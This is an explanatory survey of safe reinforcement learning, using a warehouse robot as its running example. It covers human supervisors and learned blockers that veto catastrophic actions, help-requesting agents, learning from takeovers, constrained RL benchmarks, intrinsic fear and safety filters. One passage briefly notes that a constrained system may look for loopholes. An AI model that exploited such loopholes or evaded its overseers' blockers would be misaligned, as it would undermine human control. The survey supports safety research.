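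The number of observations per attempt was low only because the agent was untrained and kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and there were about 100,000 observations for every attempt. If the researchers had started with an agent that had already learned this, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of nonstop watching, to teach the blocker one very simple rule. Saunders and colleagues think a person needs at least about 0.1 seconds to process an observation, and even at that speed the job would take two weeks.

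The formula implies that a safer agent takes more human time to supervise. It is sensible to start with a robot that has learned from demonstrations to keep away from stairs, but the supervisor would then have to wait much longer to collect examples of it going near them. Hazards that the agent reaches only late in training also prolong supervision. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms, and that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. They concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale to more complex environments.

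They suggested several ways to reduce the supervisor's workload. An agent could deliberately look for trouble at the start of training, while a person is watching, so that examples come quickly. It could also learn to seek out catastrophes in a simulator first. The supervisor could rest while the agent is in familiar territory and return when it approaches something new. In some tasks, the program could block any action that seemed to lead somewhere unfamiliar and send it to a person to judge later. Since nobody would be watching in the meantime, this works only if the program never misses a new hazard.

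### Agents that ask for help

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) built an agent that calls a person when it needs help. They focused on *irreversible states*, from which the agent can't recover by itself. For example, a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table can't continue practising until someone picks the object up. In ordinary training, a person has to keep watching for such states.

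The PAINT system trains a classifier to estimate whether the agent can still recover from its current state. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent requests help from a person, who puts everything back in place and labels some of the states the agent has passed through since the last visit.

The person needs to label only a few states, because once the agent has entered an irreversible state, every later state before the reset is irreversible too. The program therefore only has to find the first irreversible state. It asks the person whether the agent could still have recovered at the state halfway through the record. If so, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first, halving the record in the same way until it finds the state. For a record of 25,000 steps, about 15 answers are enough to label every state.

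The agent uses the labels to avoid getting stuck again. PAINT values any action that leads to an irreversible state as if the agent would receive slightly less than the worst possible reward at every step forever, so every other action has a higher value.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in simulation. The agent needed 80 resets in a task where an arm had to move a mug to a goal position and 124 in one where it had to insert a peg into a hole, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. In a maze with trenches that the agent couldn't climb out of, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels, while the comparison methods needed one for each of 200,000 steps. The number of requests also levelled off during training.

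These figures are a strong reply to the labour objection where accidents are merely inconvenient. They don't settle it for hazards in the strict sense, because PAINT requests help when the agent estimates that it is already stuck, and preventing a catastrophe would require a request before the dangerous action. A person who arrives after the warehouse robot has fallen down the stairs is too late. In the maze, Xie and colleagues also had the agent move at random once it estimated that it was trapped, to collect more varied examples of irreversible states. This helped it learn considerably faster, but random movement by a damaged robot beside a busy corridor could be dangerous.

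### Learning from takeovers

The label in the 2017 scheme records only that the person blocked an action, not how the person would have done the task. If the supervisor takes the controls instead, the whole takeover is also a demonstration that the agent can learn from directly.

In 2018, Goecks and colleagues let a person interrupt a simulated quadcopter as it learned to land on a small platform. The person first demonstrated some landings with a joystick, and the program trained a policy to imitate them. Then the policy flew by itself while the person watched and took over by holding down a trigger whenever it went wrong, so the corrections covered situations the policy couldn't yet handle. The program added these corrections to its training data and updated the policy straight away. Combining demonstrations with corrections produced better landings than demonstrations alone for the same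 amount of human interaction, and it needed 32% less data on average to reach the same performance.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, let a real vehicle learn on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A driver could override it at any time with the steering wheel, the pedals or a button. The designers didn't write a reward function. When the driver took over, the program assigned +1 to the driver's action and −1 to the action it replaced, and a learning rule similar to Q-learning spread these values to the steps where nobody had intervened.

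The vehicle drove almost at random for the first 10,000 steps, and the driver often had to take over. Takeovers then became less frequent, rose sharply at around 50,000 steps when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic, and fell again. By 80,000 steps, a little over two hours at ten steps per second, the vehicle could complete the route unaided. This process is similar to how a person learns to drive, and it shows that supervised training from scratch is possible on real roads, at least on a short route.

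In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues' supervised method had a safety cost, essentially a count of collisions, of about 32 during training. Three standard reinforcement learning methods without a supervisor had costs between 7,440 and 45,120. These totals somewhat overstate the benefit of supervision, because the unsupervised agents trained for a million steps and the supervised one for only 50,000. Per step, supervision still reduced the cost by a factor of between about 12 and 70, but 32 collisions would be unacceptable on a real road. A person who drove the simulator alone for 50,000 steps had a cost of 23, so most of the remaining collisions may reflect how well people drive in it.

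Other recent work addresses supervisors who are poor teachers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. People tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. Its actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times, although researchers often assume that people step in when the robot chooses a bad action. The corrections were often poor, and worse than the demonstrations people gave when they did the whole task themselves. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try, and add a temporary bonus to its value instead of having the robot copy it exactly. In simulation and on real robots, their method achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than competing methods.

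In the Atari experiments, a person stepped in only to prevent a catastrophe, so each label had a clear meaning. If people also step in because the robot is stuck, a blocker trained on their decisions will learn to recognise a stuck robot, which may not be in danger. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore recommends recording whether the person withdrew the robot for protection or showed it how to recover the task.

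Drivers are imperfect in similar ways. *DRARL* (2025), which used takeovers from robotaxis, found that a driver may take control casually when the car has done nothing wrong, and that such cases should not change the policy. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add in *Improving While Deployed* that drivers often react too late, so a car that copies them also learns to react late. They collected 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. For each one, their program generated versions in which the driver's correction began between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier, along with variations on the car's own plan. A second network scored these alternatives, and the program replaced the recorded trajectory only if an alternative scored clearly higher.

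After retraining on these data, the driving model completed 81.6% of difficult test scenes, compared with 70.9% before and 75.3% for a model that copied the drivers directly. Copying made the model slightly worse in scenes where another car cut in front. The test used computer reconstructions of real scenes, so the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. The results suggest that takeovers contain a lot of useful information, but that designers have to correct for the supervisor's habits to use it.

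A supervisor sometimes helps most by not intervening. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned. Under its instructions, operators do the whole task for the first three to five episodes. Later, they let the robot explore until the episode runs out of time, even when it goes badly off course. This is reasonable only because safety boundaries limit where the robot can go. The boundaries deal with the danger, as in hazard removal, so the supervisor can concentrate on teaching.

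Robots still depend heavily on human help. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot model that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes from its own attempts and from human corrections. The training roughly halved its failures, but people still had to judge the results, step in and reset the scene.

Researchers have therefore returned to the idea of automating the supervisor. The system in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) learns to predict the probability that a person would take over, and the robot uses this prediction as a warning of risk. It resembles the 2017 blocker, but it influences what the robot learns to do instead of vetoing individual actions. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that detects when a robot's exploration isn't making progress and steers it back to a more promising state. On real manipulation tasks, it reduced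 human interventions by 57% compared with the best existing methods. *Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions don't indicate improvement if failures increase, but here the average success rate rose by 8.6%.

Deng's model mostly reduces the need for people to rescue robots that are wasting time, rather than preventing accidents. A later system, *UniIntervene++* (2026), automates the decisions about when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, but still allows a person to take over for safety.

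## The case for letting the agent learn from simulated hazards

A wall and a supervisor both keep the warehouse robot from falling down the stairs, so it has no experience of falling. The third view is that an agent learns caution by encountering danger, and that it should do so in a simulator, where a fall harms nothing.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a conflict between staying safe and exploring enough to learn safe behaviour. A simulator removes this conflict because a robot can use it to find out how fast it can drive and still brake in time, or how close to an edge it can safely drive when that is the shortest route. But simulated accidents do no damage, so the designers have to specify how bad the real ones would be.

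### A limit instead of a fine

The simplest way to let an agent learn from simulated hazards is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward each time it has an accident. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a fare for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines.

Suppose careful driving completes two trips an hour with one collision every 100 hours, and reckless driving completes three trips an hour with one collision every two hours. With a fare of 20 and a fine of 30, careful driving earns 39.70 an hour and reckless driving earns 45. Raising the fine to 50 makes careful driving the better choice, by 39.50 to 35. If the fare then rises to 30, reckless driving earns more again, by 65 to 59.50.

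*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) points out that designers can't work out before training which penalty will produce the safety they want. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designers choose the accident rate they will accept, and the training program finds the fine. Accidents count towards a separate *cost*, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves

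maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Many algorithms combine the two parts into one quantity, called a Lagrangian:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The weight λ is the fine, and it changes during training:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program records the rewards and costs.
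2. The program adjusts the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c.
3. If the average cost is above d, the program raises λ. If it is below d, the program lowers λ, though never below zero.

With a limit of 0.05 collisions an hour and a fare of 20, λ would rise to about 41, at which point reckless driving would no longer be worthwhile. With a fare of 30, it would rise to about 61.

Ray and colleagues also expect a separate cost to carry over better from one task to another. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both tasks.

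### Safety Gym and its successor

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to measure progress on this problem. Its simulated robots are Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be given one of three tasks, which are to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, it must also avoid danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 environments. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

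An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the episode's cost. The researchers set the cost limit at 25. They tested two standard algorithms that ignore cost (PPO and TRPO), a Lagrangian version of each, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1.

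| Algorithm | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the cost limit, but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. Some loss is unavoidable, because PPO earned part of its reward by taking dangerous shortcuts. Doggo's results show a more serious problem. Unconstrained algorithms taught it to walk and reach goals, but the two Lagrangian methods earned at most about 5% of PPO's reward. CPO earned 55%, but exceeded the cost limit by about as much as PPO did. These figures are rough, because the researchers ran each test only three times and tuned the algorithms by hand.

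The limit also permits many accidents. The Point and Car robots each trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so a robot that averaged the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps by the end of training. That is tolerable in a simulator but would be unacceptable around real people.

Safety Gym depended on software that lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. In tasks where a robot had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO. It did less well at navigation, exceeding the cost limit in six of 20 tasks.

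Ji and colleagues also found that the cost under Lagrangian methods often swings above and below the limit during training. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest in *SGPC* that the falling penalty partly causes this. Once the policy meets the limit, λ declines, the reward dominates again and the policy drifts back towards unsafe behaviour. In their method, whenever the program expects the agent's choice to be unsafe, it looks for a nearby action with a lower predicted cost and trains the policy towards that action. This substantially reduced both the violations and the swings in their tests on Safety-Gymnasium.

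Safety-Gymnasium remains a common test in 2026. *CSPO* (2026) uses nine of its tasks to evaluate a new algorithm, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight. Safety-Gymnasium's main weakness is that it is slow, because most of it runs on ordinary processors. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark inspired by it that runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster. None of the seven constrained methods compared in the paper was best on all eight tasks. Learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved, which matters for any robot that will rely on cameras in a real building.

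### Carrying caution into a new environment

An agent that has learned to avoid simulated stairs still has to cope with real ones, which will differ in ways the designers can't fully predict. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020), the agent first trains in many harmless versions of a task, then adapts to an unfamiliar version where failure matters. The researchers compare the agent to an experienced driver in a rental car, who starts slowly and takes wide turns until the car feels familiar.

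Their method, CARL, trains a group of neural networks to predict what each action will lead to. Since the training environments differ in ways the agent can't observe, such as the width of its car, the networks learn a range of possible outcomes. In the new environment, the agent scores each possible sequence of actions A as

R(A) − λg(A)

where R(A) is the predicted reward, g(A) is the predicted risk of catastrophe, added up over the steps of the plan, and λ here is a fixed weight. The risk at each step is the proportion of networks that predict a catastrophe with more than a chosen probability. As the agent gathers data, the predictions become more precise and it has less reason to hold back.

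Zhang and colleagues gave each method only a few attempts to adapt, ten in most tasks:

- A simulated car trained at widths from 0.05 to 0.10 and then had to turn a corner at widths up to 0.20. CARL was the only method to complete the turn at the greatest width. It drove more slowly and swung wider, and sometimes backed up to finish the turn.
- A two-legged running robot, the half-cheetah, trained with various joints disabled and then had to run with its front foot disabled. CARL earned a reward of about 1,400 and had the fewest catastrophes. The two best competing methods earned nearly 1,200.
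- A cart trained to balance poles of length 0.4 to 0.8. With poles of 1.5 or longer, nearly every method failed in almost every attempt. CARL kept the pole up for longer, but didn't prevent the failure.

A second version of CARL, which judged each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards, earned a reward of only about 750 with the half-cheetah. Low reward was evidently a poor substitute for examples labelled as catastrophes. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, are more optimistic about doing without such labels. Their agent estimates how uncertain it is about the reward and chooses a policy that is robust to that uncertainty. It behaved cautiously in all of their tasks.

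CARL's results support the idea that practice with varied dangers can make an agent more careful in a new environment. But the new environments were also simulations. CARL reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them, so it would not be enough for a hazard that the designers won't accept even once.

### When the simulator is wrong

In the philosophical paper *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) shares Amodei and colleagues' objection that no simulator is perfect, and adds that an agent may miss good solutions that exist only in the real world.

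The gap is likely to be widest where people are involved, as Saunders and colleagues argued. Ray and colleagues expected this difficulty to push training into the real world, so they wanted to measure accidents during training. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't fully cover safety constraints for working with people, and that its results may not carry over to complex real applications.

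Designers can address this by varying the simulation, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that reality is more likely to fall within the range the agent has practised. This works well for a property such as a car's width, which is a single number. It is much harder to vary how pedestrians respond to a hesitant robot, because the designers would first need a model of that response. A more modest option is to use the simulator only for dangers it can reproduce. The warehouse robot could learn about stairs and braking distances in simulation, and about forklift drivers later, under supervision.

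### What an average permits

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many episodes, so an agent can meet it despite a disastrous episode. In Safety Gym, an agent could behave perfectly in 39 out of 40 episodes and act unsafely at every step of the other. Its average cost would be 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25, exactly at the limit.

Designers can give serious accidents a higher cost. If a fall down the stairs costs 1,000,000, a limit of 25 allows one fall in 40,000 episodes. A fleet of robots that completes 1,000 episodes a day could still have a fall every 40 days. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce during training. The training program updated Point and Car after batches of about 30 episodes, and more than 99.9% of such batches would contain no fall. The program would usually measure a cost of zero and lower the penalty. In a simulator, designers can partly correct for this by starting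 many episodes at the top of the stairs.

They can also choose a stricter kind of constraint. Ray and colleagues list three:

- A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level.
- A limit on *conditional value at risk* applies to the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. The agent that misbehaves in one episode out of 40 would score 500 on this measure.
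- A *per-state constraint* limits the expected cost separately in every state, so good behaviour in one place can't make up for bad behaviour in another.

These constraints address the problem directly, but researchers use them less. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues still described the limit on expected cost as the most widely adopted approach.

### Dangers the agent has forgotten

Learning about a danger in simulation helps only if the agent remembers it. The Pong agents that forgot their forbidden zone had a problem that *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had demonstrated a year earlier.

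Adventure Seeker is a very simple game in which a player moves left or right on a hill that rises to the right. The reward at each step equals the player's height, but going past either end is fatal. A good policy only has to move left above a certain point and right below it. A Q-learning agent with a neural network quickly learned to avoid the edges, but as training continued, it went back to always moving right and died. Because it had stopped falling, its recent experience showed only that higher positions earn more reward.

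Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe is near. The program permanently stores the last few states before every catastrophe. Half of the second network's training examples always come from this store, so it keeps seeing dangers that the agent now avoids. The agent's estimate of an action then moves towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

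where λ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Simply showing the agent its past catastrophes more often did not help.

The warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. In a pole-balancing task, some agents kept failing when the network recognised danger only five steps ahead, so the researchers extended the warning to 20 steps. Fear also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. In the Atari game Seaquest, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same, perhaps because the points gained outweighed the lives lost.

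Lipton and colleagues proved that the fear penalty reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy is rarely in danger. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, the average loss is at most λε, assuming the second network is accurate. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.0005 per step. The bound is much weaker for a robot whose packing table stands beside the stairs, because even the best policy would often bring it near them.

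The second network, like Saunders and colleagues' blocker, stores knowledge of danger outside the agent's policy. Unlike the blocker, it learns from catastrophes that have actually happened, so a simulator is the natural place to train it. Work on fear as a training signal continues, for example in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025).

### Learning after deployment

Designers could prevent forgetting by switching off learning when the robot leaves the simulator. Barrington objects that we want systems to keep learning after deployment, which means trying actions that may turn out badly. Designers also have less control then over what the system learns from. Barrington's example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist language from its users.

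Barrington proposes training AI systems with *absolute constraints*, which forbid certain extremely harmful acts whatever the benefits. Such acts are so unlikely to be the best choice that the agent would lose little by never exploring them. By contrast, a large enough reward can outweigh a Lagrangian penalty as long as λ is finite. In his model, the agent first compares how seriously each act can be expected to violate its duties, and considers other benefits only to break ties.

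Taken literally, a rule that allows no expected violation would forbid driving, since every trip carries some risk of killing someone. Barrington therefore rounds very small expected violations to zero. But an agent could then take a forbidden risk in many small steps, each of which rounds to zero. He suggests rounding more finely as the agent accumulates risk.

The proposal is a theoretical model that Barrington doesn't test on a learning agent. He accepts that designers would have to specify the constraints precisely and train them in properly, because a system may look for loopholes. A warehouse robot with an absolute ban on driving over an edge would also have to recognise an edge, which it could learn most safely in a simulator.

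## Effects on learning speed and final performance

Protection can reduce an agent's performance. In Safety Gym, the algorithms that came closest to meeting the accident limit earned only a quarter to a third as much reward as PPO, which had no limit. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that safety filters, the programs that replace dangerous actions, can avoid a similar loss, though many researchers expect one. They prove that an agent with an ideal filter can perform as well in the long run as the best policy that never causes an accident.

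### The filter as part of the environment

Suppose a filter brakes the warehouse robot every time it tries to drive over the edge of the stairs. The learning algorithm receives only the robot's proposed action, the next state and the reward. In these data, the action "drive over the edge" has the same result as braking.

Oh and colleagues therefore count the filter as part of the environment. If the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter carries out φ(s, a), which may be a itself or a replacement. The result is a new Markov decision process, the *filtered MDP*, with transition probabilities and rewards

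P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

where P and r belong to the original environment. An interruption that always fires in the same circumstances, with the same effect, is therefore mathematically a changed environment, just as a wall is. A person with a remote control doesn't fit this description so well. If they get tired in the afternoon, the environment changes while the robot is learning.

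The filter has to keep the agent inside the *safe set*, the states from which some sequence of actions avoids every hazard forever. The agent can leave this set before it reaches a hazard. For example, if the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. If it is heading straight for the stairs at that speed from half a metre away, it can't avoid the fall. At 1 metre per second it needs only 25 centimetres, so the same position is safe.

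A *perfect safety filter* meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

1. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter carries out an action that is certain to keep it in the safe set.
2. If the proposed action already does so, the filter leaves it alone.

According to the theorem, three things hold with such a filter. First, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the filtered one, as long as its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run with the same filter at deployment, comes within ε of the best return that any perfectly safe policy can achieve.

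The proof of the third claim depends on the second condition. The optimal value of a state in the filtered MDP is the maximum over all actions the agent could propose. The filter replaces unsafe proposals with safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the agent can execute exactly the safe actions. The maximum is therefore the same as if the agent had chosen among the safe actions directly.

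The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It measures performance against the best safe policy, so it leaves out any reward an agent might have gained from a dangerous shortcut. It doesn't cover how fast the agent learns or how well it performs with the filter removed.

### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

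Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, using the Car robot. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square boundary. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing the boundary.

Nobody can compute a perfect filter for this robot. The exact method works for up to about six continuous dimensions, and the robot's observations have 40 in one task and 72 in the other. The researchers instead trained a neural network to estimate how safe each situation was, together with a fallback policy that tries to avoid accidents. They built two filters from these:

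- The value-based filter trusted the network's estimate, and used the fallback policy whenever the estimate was too low.
- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the simulated robot came safely to a stop.

With the rollout-based filter, the robot had no violations in five training runs of each task. Each run lasted 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or soft actor-critic (SAC) had without a filter. SAC is a standard algorithm that the filtered agents also used. In the unfiltered SAC runs, a violation ended the episode.

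The robot also performed at least as well with either filter as it did without one. In Goal, the filtered agents matched SAC, and CPO reached the same level only after much longer training. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and ended with a higher return, probably because the reward for speed pushes an unprotected robot into the boundary, so it spends much of its training on failed attempts. The filter made less difference to learning speed in Goal, where the robot can often take the shortest path without approaching an obstacle.

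These results support the theorem, but they don't count the training of the fallback policy. It trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the agents that used it. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, so it presumably had many simulated accidents. Designers can reuse a filter for other tasks with the same robot and hazards, so they don't have to repeat this training for each task. The test was also easier than the original Safety Gym, because the pillars and boundary stayed in the same place in every episode.

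### A margin that is too wide

The theorem requires a filter that never blocks a safe action, but real filters usually block some. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains why. To verify an action, a program typically calculates a set that includes every state the action could lead to, given the uncertainties, and checks that every state in the set is safe. The set also includes states the action could not lead to, so the program may reject a safe action, though it never accepts an unsafe one if its model is sound.

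Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the packing table in 6 steps by driving along the edge of the stairwell. An over-cautious filter forbids the two rows of squares nearest the stairs. The robot then has to move two squares away from the edge, drive past the stairs and move two squares back, which takes 10 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a delivery reward of 1 is worth

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735 by the short route

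0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 by the long one

The margin reduces the robot's reward by about 19%. Further training can't recover the loss, because the robot has already learned the best route available. A wall around the same squares would reduce the reward by the same amount, because the loss depends on where the designers put the boundary, not on whether they enforce it by removing hazards or by interrupting the robot.

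The discounted figure may understate the practical loss, because if the robot only repeated this trip, it would make 40% fewer deliveries an hour. If the margin were only one row wide, the trip would take 8 steps and the discounted loss would be about 10%.

The two methods differ in how narrow a margin they allow. A wall can stand right beside the stairs if the robot survives bumping into it, while a filter has to leave room for braking. The filter can let a slow robot go closer than a fast one, and checking more often reduces the margin. If the filter checks only when the agent chooses an action, five times a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres between checks. At a hundred checks a second, it travels 1 centimetre. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use frequent checks, each verifying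 only that the robot could move for one more short step and then stop safely.

### Emergency stops

Excluding part of the environment can also help an agent learn, because the agent has less to explore. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studies emergency stops that end an episode as soon as the agent enters a state that a competent expert would rarely visit. A person can trigger the stop, or a program can learn when to trigger it from recordings of an expert. The recordings need to show only which states the expert visited, so a video may be enough.

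The agent receives no further reward once an episode is stopped. Ainsworth and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so stopping early can never benefit the agent. Their method would need adjusting for the warehouse robot, which is penalized for each step and so could benefit from being stopped early.

The price is that the agent may never learn a good route through the excluded states. Let J be the expected total reward of an episode, H the number of steps in it, and h(s) the probability that the expert visits state s at least once. The loss is then at most

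J(expert) − J(best policy with stops) ≤ H Σ h(s)

where the sum runs over the excluded states. The reasoning is simple. If the expert would have stayed out of all these states, the stops cost nothing. The probability that the expert enters at least one of them is no greater than the sum, and the most an agent can lose in an episode is H. For an episode of 200 steps and a sum of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 200.

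Excluding states from training leaves the agent with fewer to learn about. One standard upper bound on the reward lost during learning includes a term that grows with the square of the number of states, so excluding half of them cuts this term to a quarter.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested the method on a version of FrozenLake, a small game in which a character must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. They excluded the half of the states that an expert was least likely to visit. Over 100 trials with each of two learning algorithms, the agents learned much faster and finished only slightly below the level they would have reached without being interrupted. The researchers report that their method speeds up learning by up to roughly tenfold.

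In two tasks with continuous movement, the stops also prevented bad habits. An agent learning to balance a pendulum normally began by spinning it as fast as possible, but the stops ended such attempts early. Many half-cheetah robots trained without stops flipped onto their backs and scooted along instead of running. With stops, the agents learned faster and more reliably, and ended up running better than agents that could explore the whole environment.

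The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers needed a good policy before they could place the stops. In the continuous tasks, they first trained several agents without stops and took the limits from the best one. The expert policy doesn't have to be excellent, however. In FrozenLake, stops based on deliberately weakened experts still worked well, and ten recorded episodes were sometimes enough. The theoretical guarantee for stops learned from recordings requires far more data. With 100 states, it would take about 3.8 million recordings to ensure, with 95% confidence, that errors in estimating the expert's behavior add no more than 0.1 × H to the loss.

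An agent trained with stops can continue learning in the full environment and may recover the small loss in performance. That is reasonable if the excluded states were merely unpromising, but if some were hazards, the agent would need another form of protection from them. An expert in a warehouse would usually keep well away from the stairs, so during training the stops would probably trigger some distance before the edge.

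### Replacing, projecting and masking

A filter that blocks an action has to supply another, and the choice affects what the agent learns. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods:

- *Replacement* substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the original. It may be a fixed fallback such as braking, or a random choice among the safe actions.
- *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.
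- *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, as when the designers delete "move towards the stairs".

Removing hazards and interrupting the learner give the agent different experience. Suppose a robot can move at any velocity from −2 to 2 metres per second (negative values mean reversing), but only velocities between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe in its current position. An untrained policy that chooses evenly across the full range will propose an unsafe velocity 75% of the time.

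| Method | Velocities the robot actually tries |
|---|---|
| Replacement by braking | 0 in 75% of steps, otherwise spread evenly over the safe range |
| Projection | −0.5 or 0.5 in 75% of steps, otherwise spread evenly |
| Random replacement | Spread evenly over the safe range |
| Masking by rescaling the range | Spread evenly over the safe range |

With projection, the agent gathers most of its experience at the limit of what is safe. Random replacement gives it more varied experience, at least early on, but may later disrupt a good policy that still occasionally proposes unsafe actions.

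Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadcopter. All the methods kept the agent safe, but replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. It is also comparatively simple to build. The tasks are small, so this is weak evidence about a busy warehouse. Replacement still has a practical advantage there, because it requires only a check on one action and a known fallback, while masking requires the program to work out a reasonably large set of safe actions before the agent can choose. In a complex situation with little time, a fallback may be the only feasible option.

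The designers must also decide which action to record when the filter intervenes. If the robot proposes to drive over the edge and the filter makes it brake, they could record the outcome under either action. Bista recommends training the value network on the action the robot carried out. Krasowski and colleagues think this suits algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions, such as Q-learning. Algorithms that assume all the data come from the agent's current policy should do better with the action the robot proposed.

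### When different proposals have the same result

Projection has another drawback, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls *action aliasing*. Suppose the best velocity in the example is 0.3 metres per second, but the policy proposes 2. The filter reduces this to 0.5. If the policy proposes 1.9 instead, the filter still reduces it to 0.5, and the reward is the same. The agent gets no sign that a lower velocity would be better until it proposes less than 0.5.

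A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, correcting a proposal of 2 to 0.5 gives a penalty of (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25, while correcting a proposal of 0.6 gives a penalty of only 0.01. Each small reduction in the proposal now increases the reward, which leads the policy back towards the safe range.

Markgraf and colleagues used this problem to compare two ways of including the projection in training. Designers can treat the projection as part of the environment, as in the filtered MDP, or build it into the policy, so that the learning algorithm calculates how each change to a proposed action would alter the corrected action. The best achievable return is the same either way. The learning steps are also identical for one common class of algorithms, in which the policy chooses actions at random and the program estimates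 only the value of states.

Whether the projection is part of the policy or the environment matters when the policy always chooses the same action in a given state. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm correctly calculates that changing the proposal from 2 to 1.9 has no effect, so it leaves the proposal at 2. If it is part of the environment, the algorithm has to estimate the effect from experience, and errors in the estimate may by chance push the policy out of the region where small changes have no effect.

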